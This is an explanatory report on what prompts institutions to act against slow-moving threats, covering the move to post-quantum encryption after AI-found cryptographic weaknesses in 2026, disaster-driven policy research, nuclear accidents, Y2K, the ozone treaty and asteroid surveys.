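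President Donald Trump signed an order on 22 June setting new federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031. Its official number is 14412 (Federal Register, 2026), though the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives 14409. The deadlines cover only "high value" and "high impact" systems and exclude national security systems, which have their own rules. The order also told officials to propose a rule by 19 December requiring some government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

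News reports disagree about the deadline for the full transition. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, while *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that 2030 replaced 2035 for the whole transition. The order doesn't mention 2035.

It provides no new money either, since agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The law firm Wiley points out in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) that power companies, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure get help with planning but no deadline unless they are also contractors. If a quantum computer able to break current encryption arrived in 2030, the deadline for digital signatures would be at least a year too late.

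### Weaknesses in the encryption now in use

The next warning was about AI rather than quantum computing. On 28 November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that leading AI companies were holding back important discoveries about cryptography. The next day 21 cryptographers announced that they would review such findings. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence confirmed a practical break at that point. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), *The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography.

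On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

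The same day, eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, called for a faster move to quantum-safe encryption. *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning* (Eddy, 2026) gives the number as nine. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal". British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

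Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies didn't reveal their methods or say which systems are weak. They had expected the migration of their own systems to be "several years out", but now plan to complete it in the first half of 2027 and to finish the most critical systems earlier.

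Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to look for several methods, including most elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than expected, while RSA and P-384 might serve as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies reported no leap in quantum hardware. Prince gave broader advice, telling organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

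The guidance is weak evidence for either view. Garrett (2026) argues in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so a method's absence from its list doesn't mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin add that the methods the NSA told operators to remove were all unapproved for national security systems, and that the guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. Two days later the companies confirmed that the weaknesses were real. Nobody outside the briefings can yet tell how close those weaknesses are to a usable attack.

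Organisations should therefore treat z in Mosca's inequality as the time until any attack that works, though most had treated it as the time until a quantum computer arrives. An attack in which AI exploits a flaw using ordinary computers could come sooner, and many more people could carry it out.

### A separate doubt about the replacements

On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic published separate results about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Some early reports linked these results to the NSA's advisory, but Anthropic and OpenAI say they are unrelated to the weaknesses in current encryption.

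An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a new quantum attack on the kind of lattices these standards use. Anthropic had shared drafts of the papers with outside cryptographers and the American government on 16 November. The cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) alongside the papers.

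The attack matters because it means larger blocks in the lattice add much less protection than cryptographers had hoped. If n is the size of each block and the number of blocks is fixed, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly like n to the power log n, leaving out constants. Cryptographers had hoped for something more like 2 to the power n. On these simplified formulas, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the attacker's work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹, instead of from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

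The attack is useless for now because its constants are too large. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks take less computation. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and add blocks to get stronger, so the improvement doesn't apply directly to how they scale.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether a real break will then take fewer resources. CIRG still recommends continuing the move, because a quantum computer would need far less power to break the old systems than to run this attack on the new ones. The other papers increased confidence in simpler lattices, which are slower to use but may give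 attackers less structure to exploit.

AI had already weakened another post-quantum design in 2026. In July the company reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that one of its models had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme NIST was still evaluating. HAWK's designers then withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, sees this as good news because the flaw was found during evaluation, before anyone relied on the scheme. Wetmore's employer sells encryption products, but the argument is sound for HAWK. It offers less reassurance about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because organisations are already installing them.

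### Why build systems that can change again?

Even the new standards might fail one day, so an organisation gains by making its next replacement quicker than this one. Engineers call this "crypto-agility", which means knowing where each algorithm runs and being able to swap it without redesigning the product.

Suppose researchers have a 2% chance each year of breaking a given encryption scheme, or about a 33% chance over twenty years. If the scheme is broken, an organisation that needs eight years to replace it could be exposed for all eight, while one that needs a year would be exposed for only one. The faster organisation also has less reason to wait for a perfect algorithm, because it can more easily reverse a bad choice.

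CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker must break both. In the same example, two unrelated schemes would have an 11% chance of both failing within twenty years. The benefit shrinks if the two can fail together. Many web connections now pair ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve in case ordinary computers can break ML-KEM. If Valsorda is right about such curves, they add less protection than engineers thought. NIST has chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup to ML-KEM, and CIRG wants NIST to standardise more alternatives.

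A flexible system that accepts both old and new methods may let an attacker trick it into using the old one. Owners therefore have to switch the old method off, but they can't do this while they still need to serve people with older browsers. Some equipment can't accept updates. Otto reports that the NSA told operators to identify such equipment and warned that systems bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years.

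### Who has switched?

By April 2026, more than 65% of human (non-bot) traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. The company had started preparing in 2019 and turned it on for all its customers' websites in 2022, before NIST finished its standards. Most website owners and visitors did nothing themselves. A few companies control the main browsers and much of the network, so when they updated their software, millions of connections changed together.

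That figure overstates how well the internet as a whole is protected. It covers the link between a visitor and Cloudflare, but not necessarily the link from Cloudflare to the website's server, or traffic inside a company. It also measures only encryption that protects against harvesting.

Quantum-safe signatures lag far behind quantum-safe encryption. Until recently, engineers had little reason to adopt them early, because they add no protection until someone can forge the old kind. They are also much larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for one using P-256, and a browser usually checks several signatures each time it connects. Browsers, certificate issuers and website owners all have to change, and then replace any passwords and access keys that the old system might have exposed. Cloudflare expects this to take years. It plans to offer quantum-safe signatures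 to website visitors by mid-2027 and to finish its transition in 2029, ten years after it began.

Most organisations have done much less. In a 2025 poll of more than 2,600 technology professionals by the professional association ISACA, 62% were worried that quantum computers would break internet encryption before the new methods were in place, but only 5% said it was a high priority for their organisation. The poll didn't use a random sample, and some of these organisations may have gained protection through their suppliers without noticing.

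### What acted as the trigger?

Each of these decisions followed new information rather than an attack. In 2015 the trigger was an announcement by the NSA, which people trusted more than outside experts because they assumed it knew more. The next trigger was probably a set of new estimates, in spring 2026, of how small a code-breaking machine could be. The June order followed within three months, though it doesn't cite them, so the connection is unproven. In December the trigger was a confidential finding that a few companies had shared with the government.

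Such findings worked better here than the pandemic exercises did in Britain, probably for two reasons. By 2026 a standard replacement existed, so an alarmed official or manager could order a specific change. Some of the people who understood the warning could also act on it themselves. Google's researchers produced the estimates, and Google makes Chrome and Android. British officials who found gaps during an exercise, by contrast, had to persuade ministers and other departments to fill them.

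Anthropic and OpenAI's new deadline also suggests that the move usually takes so long partly because institutions give it low priority. The two companies cut a job of several years to less than seven months. A power company with thousands of old devices couldn't do the same, but it could probably move faster than it plans to.

Fixed rules have also helped. From 1 January 2027, products newly bought for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The government set that date before AI models found the weaknesses, so suppliers already had a reason to prepare.

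The timing was also lucky. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2020, there would have been no approved replacement. Engineers had spent years preparing for a quantum computer, and that work gave them a defence against a different threat that few of them had expected.

Organisations may find the next trigger harder to see. Google withheld its algorithm, Oratomic left out important details, and the AI companies are keeping their methods secret. They have good reasons, since publishing could help attackers, but anyone who relied on published estimates to decide when to act must now rely on what the NSA and a few companies choose to disclose.

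## Do disasters and near misses reliably bring action?

Many people believe institutions act on a threat only after a disaster. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, argues that lasting international rules "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and more often follow a systemic failure. Its examples are the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017.

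Governments sometimes act without a disaster, as Denmark did when it restricted antibiotics on farms and the Netherlands did when it created the Delta Fund. Disasters also don't always lead to action. Chatham House lists only disasters that led to new rules, so its examples can't show how often disasters lead to none. Researchers who have counted both outcomes find that disasters have a weak and uneven effect on policy.

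### How a disaster can open a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in a 1984 book that new policies need three things, which develop mostly independently. Officials have to see a problem, specialists need a workable proposal, and the public mood and the people in office have to favour it. Kingdon, who based the book on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy, called these the problem, policy and politics "streams". A policy window is open only while advocates can bring all three together. Many advocates already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem that will make people listen.

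Worsening statistics can draw attention to a problem, but a sudden "focusing event" often does it faster. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests possible harm. Its harm falls mainly on one area or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

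The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a deadlock in Congress that had held up a law on oil spills for years. The resulting law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, phased in double hulls for tankers, according to AI Impacts, a research group.

Most disasters have a limited effect on policy. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his original theory "at best incomplete" because it assumed that disasters help people learn what went wrong. People on all sides of a dispute can use the same disaster to argue for what they already wanted. He now thinks an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but can't create new policies by itself.

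DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, note that windows for policy change tend to open as people gain experience from several events, and that a single event usually isn't enough. They also argue that COVID-19 wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it spread gradually, experts had expected a pandemic, and it affected the whole world.

Two of the other slow threats don't fit the definition well either. Resistant bacteria kill people a few at a time, and anyone who broke today's encryption would have good reason to hide it. Coastal floods fit much better, which may be one reason so many sea defences were built after a flood.

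Kingdon's and Birkland's ideas help explain a reform after it has happened, but they predict little. Birkland says nobody can know how much attention an event will attract until it has done so.

### Policy after natural disasters

The broadest test comes from Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Under a 2005 international agreement, governments rated their own progress on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared the average scores of 85 countries in 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and checked whether scores rose more where disasters in the earlier period had been unusually frequent or severe for that country.

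Disasters did not reliably bring action in the countries studied. About three-quarters of them reported some improvement, but its correlation with disasters was very weak and slightly negative. This was true whether disasters were measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses, and adjusting for national income and starting scores made no difference. Countries with similar disasters also responded very differently. Economic losses were 5.5 times the long-term average in Chile and 3.4 times in Japan, which had just suffered the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile's score then rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's didn't change.

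These results count against a large effect everywhere, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. A disaster can reveal gaps that officials hadn't noticed, so they might rate themselves more harshly just as they begin to improve. Also, if a government suffered a flood in 2008 and passed reforms in 2009, the reforms would raise its starting score and make its later progress look smaller.

A later comparison of 549 cities used the actions that cities reported instead of scores. The cities listed 3,604 measures for adapting to climate change in 2018 and 2019, and 47% of these addressed a type of disaster that had recently struck the region. Some of that 47% would have happened anyway, since a city on a flood plain always has reason to prepare for floods. The number of deaths in a disaster made little difference to how many measures of this kind followed. Costlier disasters led to more of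 them, but only in countries with stable politics and civil services that appoint people on merit.

Cities in places with more frequent disasters also took fewer measures against hazards they hadn't recently faced. Britain similarly concentrated on flu before COVID-19. This focus on familiar threats is a serious weakness when the next one may be of a new kind.

### Do climate disasters lead to climate laws?

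Several studies examine whether extreme weather leads governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions. This is a harder test, because a country can't protect itself from the next storm by cutting its own emissions. Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, found that neither natural disasters nor unusual temperatures led to climate policy reforms between 1990 and 2018. According to Research2Reality, Rowan used 11 measures of climate policy, including new laws and renewable energy generation, and looked for effects up to three years later.

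Even political talk seems to change little after disasters. LSE describes a study that found no increase in European parties' attention to environmental issues after deadly extreme weather.

Other researchers have found that disasters bring action in some countries. Using data from 2008 to 2017, Peterson (2021) found in *Silver Lining to Extreme Weather Events?* that extreme weather prompted climate action only in highly functioning democracies. Gazmararian and Milner found in 2025 that disasters led to climate laws only in high-risk countries, according to PoliSciData's *Why Disasters Lead to Climate Laws*. Both results are plausible, but they need testing on new data, because if researchers divide countries in enough ways, some group will appear to respond by chance.

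The worst disasters might even slow climate policy. *Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a model in which a disaster makes voters more worried about the climate, which gives the government a reason to act. But the disaster also destroys wealth, which makes spending on the future more painful.

Suppose the value of an extra pound to a country is inversely proportional to its income. A disaster that destroys 1% of national income then makes each remaining pound about 1% more valuable, so even a small rise in the perceived benefit of prevention justifies spending more on it. If the disaster destroys 20% of income, each remaining pound becomes 25% more valuable, and the government will spend more on prevention only if its perceived benefit rises by at least 25%.

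Galanis and colleagues illustrate this with the storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. The countries with the most damage saw the largest rises in concern about global warming, but the smallest increases in climate laws over the next two decades. In Luxembourg, damage equalled 3% of national income, and the share of people seriously concerned rose by about 30%. Yet Luxembourg was the only country compared that didn't pass climate laws more often in those two decades than in the 1980s.

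A shortage of money is a weak explanation for this. In the simple example, a 3% loss makes money only about 3% more valuable, and a loss of that size would hardly delay laws until 2010. The comparison covers few countries and counts laws without measuring their strength. Galanis and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a definitive test.

### How quickly alertness fades

Households respond to disasters, but the effect wears off. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across the United States over eighteen years that included 643 large regional floods. After a flood, the number of policies per person in the affected communities rose by up to 9%, then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

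Prices don't explain this pattern, because the federal government sets them and a flood doesn't raise them. New information doesn't explain it well either, because most communities have decades of flood records and one more flood adds little information about the risk. Insurance purchases also rose in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a local television market with one that had. The increase there was about a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years.

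The effect may fade because people forget, or because those who remember move away and newcomers don't know. It faded faster in growing communities, so moving probably explains part of it. A more recent study of places where flood insurance is voluntary found an even shorter effect, a 7% rise that disappeared within five years.

A flood with a 1% chance of returning each year has a 91% chance of not returning within nine years. Most of the extra policies would therefore lapse before anyone needed them. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing insurance could preserve the higher level of cover. A government could similarly pass a permanent rule while people still remember the disaster.

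People can learn even less from near misses, which are useful warnings only if people recognise how much luck was involved. In a 2008 study by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people read about a space mission that had escaped failure only by luck. They rated its manager almost as highly as the manager of a mission that had simply succeeded.

### Three nuclear accidents

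Americans treated the near miss at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as a warning. On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission investigated, and the federal regulator strengthened its rules on operator training and emergency planning.

By December the industry had also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. An accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to want the others' plants inspected.

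Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, and in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering voluntary safety inspections. Nobody negotiated a treaty. The accident had exposed failures that the United States could fix by itself.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted two treaties. One requires countries to promptly warn others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other helps them arrange emergency assistance.

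This speed depended on earlier work. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, and it had staff who could draft treaties. The Soviet Union was a member, so Cold War rivals didn't have to agree on a new place to negotiate.

The two treaties dealt with the easiest part of the problem and did not make any reactor safer. Governments didn't adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. The last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until December 2000.

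In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the 1994 nuclear safety treaty to require safety improvements, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. National responses went much further. Japan shut down its reactors for safety checks and replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022.

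What governments still had to fix, and at what cost, explains these differences better than the severity of the accidents does. Three Mile Island did the least harm but brought deep reform at home, and Fukushima brought no treaty despite its high severity rating. Chernobyl showed that countries had no duty to warn their neighbours, and creating one cost little. By 2011 that duty existed, and the remaining proposals would have forced some countries to pay for improvements to old reactors. Winds had also carried much of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific, so fewer countries had suffered damage.

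### What makes a warning shot work?

People who expect a frightening AI incident to bring countries together often cite Chernobyl. A 2025 review of warning shots tested this hope against four main cases, which were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. It concluded that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

- An institution already exists that has technical expertise and can bring governments together.
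- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests are aligned.
- A workable solution is ready.

According to the review, Chernobyl met all of these conditions, while Three Mile Island caused no harm across borders. COVID-19 caused harm everywhere and the WHO already existed, but countries disputed the origin of the virus and put their own populations first.

The review's choice of cases limits what we can learn from it. It included both successes and failures, but it chose well-documented events that people in AI governance already discuss, and events are more likely to become famous if they led to action. The review therefore misses forgotten warnings that met several of the conditions but led to no action.

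Four cases are also too few to show which conditions matter, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and four cases cover at most four. The review describes its conditions as overlapping and presents them as a rough guide, not a predictive model.

Aligned interests are the hardest factor to use for prediction, because the clearest sign that governments' interests were aligned is the agreement itself. An investigator could avoid this problem by asking, before any agreement, which countries would have to pay for the proposed remedy. After Fukushima, the answer would have been countries with many old reactors.

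Counting agreements is also a poor way to measure protection. The Pandemic Agreement counts as a success even though it isn't in force, while the American inspections after Three Mile Island don't count because they weren't international. A better test would start from a broad list of warnings and score each for the five conditions before looking at what followed. Some of the cases could come from AI Impacts' wider catalogue, which includes oil spills and extreme weather.

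The case for a ready solution is stronger than the others because additional evidence supports it. The Dutch had a design before the 1953 flood, and South Korea had an American law to borrow from after MERS. NIST had already approved replacements when Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some current encryption.

### Which triggers brought lasting protection?

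The histories of pandemics, antibiotics, sea defences and encryption include five main kinds of trigger. In the table, "lasting" means a measure stayed in force or in use for years.

| Trigger | Pandemics | Antibiotic resistance | Rising seas | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm suffered | Lasting: South Korea's fast approval of tests after MERS | Partial: Britain's limits on drugs in animal feed after resistant salmonella | Lasting: the Delta Works and Thames Barrier after the 1953 flood | No public case |
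| Revised estimate or new finding | Mostly plans: Britain's lessons from Exercise Cygnus | Lasting: Denmark's bans after tests on farm animals | Lasting so far: the Delta Fund after the 2008 report | Unfinished: earlier deadlines after lower estimates of the quantum computer needed, and again after AI companies found weaknesses in current encryption |
| Legal order or deadline | Mostly plans: the WHO's 2012 deadline for laboratories and response teams | Lasting: EU bans as Sweden's exemption ran out | No clear case | Too early to tell: the American purchasing rule from January 2027 |
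| Cheaper or easier remedy | No clear case | Delayed: American restrictions long after Denmark had shown that a ban cost little | Lasting: the Thames Barrier, once large ships no longer needed to pass it | Partial: wider use of post-quantum methods as standards arrived |
| Move by a leading firm | No clear case | Partial: American limits on growth promoters after pressure from food companies | None yet: insurers' withdrawal from risky coasts | Lasting: the web's move away from SHA-1 when browsers stopped accepting it |

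These are well-known cases in which someone usually acted, so the table can't show how often each trigger works. Several triggers also combined. The Thames Barrier, for example, needed both the 1953 flood and the later change in shipping.

Even so, the kind of trigger doesn't explain which measures lasted, because new findings led to firm bans in Denmark but mostly to unfinished work in Britain. The Danish government could stop the use of a drug with a single order, and the ban would stay in force unless someone repealed it. British officials had 22 lessons to carry out across many organisations, and each needed people to keep working on it after ministers had lost interest.

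Deadlines worked when missing them had consequences. EU governments knew that Sweden would lose its exemption if they did nothing, and visitors to websites that kept SHA-1 would have seen a security warning. The WHO's deadline carried no penalty, and most countries missed it.

Leading firms made the most difference when they controlled the system that had to change. Google and Microsoft could make their browsers reject old certificates, which left website owners little choice but to replace them. An insurer that stops covering a dangerous coast protects itself from losses, but it can't make anyone build a sea wall.

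## When have institutions acted before the harm came?

In three well-known cases, governments and companies acted before a forecast danger became a disaster. They repaired computers before the year 2000, agreed to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and searched for large asteroids that might hit the Earth. The computer problem was the only one of the three dangers with a known date.

### The year-2000 problem

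To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so 1960 became 60. In 1999, a program could subtract 60 from 99 to find that someone born in 1960 was 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. Similar errors could corrupt interest payments, bills and stock records.

Programmers had known about the Year 2000 problem for decades, but most organisations did the repairs between about 1995 and 1999. According to the Senate committee report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, managers delayed because they found the cost hard to justify to taxpayers or shareholders, and because few wanted their names attached to a repair that might fail.

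Regulators gave companies stronger reasons to prepare for the Year 2000 computer problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets, reminded public companies that anti-fraud law covered what they told investors about their readiness. It also took action against brokers who failed to report theirs. Managers who ignored the problem therefore risked a penalty before 2000 as well as a breakdown afterwards. Congress's auditors reported on progress, and a congressman graded federal agencies every quarter.

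Legal liability could also discourage companies from sharing what they knew about faulty products, because they might be sued. In October 1998 Congress limited liability for statements made in good faith, and in 1999 it passed a law to discourage frivolous claims. Industries then checked their suppliers. Banks, for example, assessed telephone companies, which assessed power companies. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) calls it crucial that responsibility moved from technical staff to top managers.

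The American government and businesses spent about $100 billion on Y2K, or roughly $360 per person. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*.

### Was the money wasted?

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, and some credit card companies billed customers twice. A student columnist in The Harvard Crimson complained that Italy had spent far less than the United States and done just fine.

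Because of the preparedness paradox, a quiet New Year can't show whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. Comparing countries that spent different amounts is a better test, but the Senate committee gave several reasons why low spenders might have escaped:

- Countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia relied less on computers, and their systems were less interconnected.
- Late starters could use tools and experience that others had already paid for, so they made repairs faster than observers expected.
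- Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.
- Multinational companies repaired their own systems abroad and pressed their host countries to prepare.
- Staff were standing by to fix faults or run services by hand.

Some failures also went unreported. The official international website listed no incidents in 32 countries, including several where reliable news services had found many.

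These explanations partly support the critics. If starting late with tools developed elsewhere was good enough, some countries saved money by waiting. But not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools.

Some of the forecasts were also badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery and other equipment, to fail. Tests in late 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001%, or 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Earlier testing might have avoided a lot of unnecessary work.

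Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending to fire insurance and calls companies that did nothing lucky. The comparison is a good argument for buying protection, but it doesn't show that the price was right. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but it was assessing a campaign it had helped to lead. A House panel reached the same verdict about federal spending without investigating waste, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000). The panel reasoned that private companies wouldn't have spent so much on an imaginary problem. Because the faults were real, much of the work was probably worthwhile, but nobody has a good estimate of how much was wasted.

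### From a theory to the first bans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and apparently harmless chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. Some CFCs last more than a century, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

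The case for controls rested on this theory for more than a decade. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the treaty that followed, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the results of computer models changed each time scientists refined them.

American consumers turned away from CFC sprays before any regulation took effect, and the market collapsed between 1976 and 1978, as Benedick notes elsewhere. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada also restricted them. Sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other gases.

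Congress had also made further action easier. A 1977 law let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so officials didn't have to prove that damage had occurred.

DuPont, the largest CFC maker, resisted wider controls for years. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international limits, and DuPont supported them too. The Option Space credits this change to profitable substitutes that DuPont had already developed. But Benedick says the treaty's targets could not at first be met with the best available technology, and that the race for substitutes began after governments signed it. Both accounts can be true if DuPont had promising chemicals but no reason to mass-produce them while CFCs stayed cheap.

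American companies also had a competitive reason to support a treaty. Their own government might restrict them anyway, and a treaty would bind their European rivals too. Falkner (2005) argues that business interests in favour of regulation are key to effective environmental agreements. European producers fought the controls. Benedick's team found an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker.

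### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Popular histories such as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* present the treaty as a response to this "ozone hole".

According to Benedick, the ozone hole wasn't part of the scientific case for the treaty. He says most scientists considered it an anomaly during the talks, because it didn't fit their models and might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone at the latitudes where most people live. Scientists didn't establish that CFCs caused the hole until March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed.

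The order of events partly supports Benedick. The spray bans came years before the discovery of the hole, and governments had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. But the hole was public knowledge by the time formal talks on the protocol began in December 1986. Frightening news can influence voters and ministers even if negotiators don't use it as evidence. The hole probably added urgency to an effort already under way.

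The ozone hole had a much clearer effect on what governments did after the 1987 treaty. That treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999 and freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons. Once scientists confirmed the cause of the hole, governments agreed in 1990 to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

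Governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol quickly because they had designed it to change. Expert panels regularly reviewed the science and the available substitutes. If governments couldn't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority that included the main users could tighten the limits on listed chemicals for everyone, without each country having to ratify the change. Adding chemicals to the list did require ratification, but the list still grew from 8 to more than 90.

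This design let governments start with a modest commitment while still arguing about the size of the danger. It also made it clear to companies that the market for CFCs would shrink, which made research into substitutes worth paying for.

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before they had proof, but after the damage had begun. In 1988 scientists found that the layer had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Over Antarctica, chlorine had risen from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion before it had any visible effect on ozone.

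### A search for large asteroids

Of the three cases, asteroids most closely match a threat with an unknown date. But astronomers can often track an asteroid for long enough to calculate its path many decades ahead. They then know when it might hit or, far more often, can rule out an impact.

At the request of Congress, NASA held a workshop on how to speed up the search for asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. The workshop's 1992 report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, proposed an international network of telescopes that would cut the time needed to find nearly all the large ones from several centuries to about 25 years. An asteroid on a dangerous orbit typically passes fairly near the Earth hundreds of times before it could hit, so a search would usually give plenty of warning. It would give much less warning of comets arriving from the outer solar system.

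In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That year a House committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every asteroid and comet wider than 1 km whose orbit crosses the Earth's, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. The impacts probably helped prompt this request, but Congress had requested the first study before anyone discovered the comet.

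NASA set up a programme office in 1998 and aimed to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km by 2008. It was close by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and has since passed the target. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 found and estimates that 50 remain, so astronomers have found about 95%.

The search was also cheap. *Searching for NEAs from Earth or Space* estimates its cost at about $100 million over ten years, a thousandth of what Americans spent on the year-2000 problem. If an asteroid this large strikes once every 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in the next century is 1 in 5,000. The search is then worth its cost if early warning would prevent at least $500 billion of damage. An impact with global effects could easily do more damage than that, though a warning helps only if people can deflect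 the asteroid or protect themselves.

### The goal that NASA missed

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. There are about 25,000 of these objects, and they could devastate a region. They are much harder to find than larger asteroids because, at the same distance, a 140-metre asteroid reflects only about a fiftieth as much light as a similar one 1 km wide.

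NASA had found 24% by 2014 and about 45% by August 2025. At that pace, it would reach 90% around 2049. The astronomer Amy Mainzer told Congress that NASA missed the deadline because it lacked telescopes that were sensitive enough, according to Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*.

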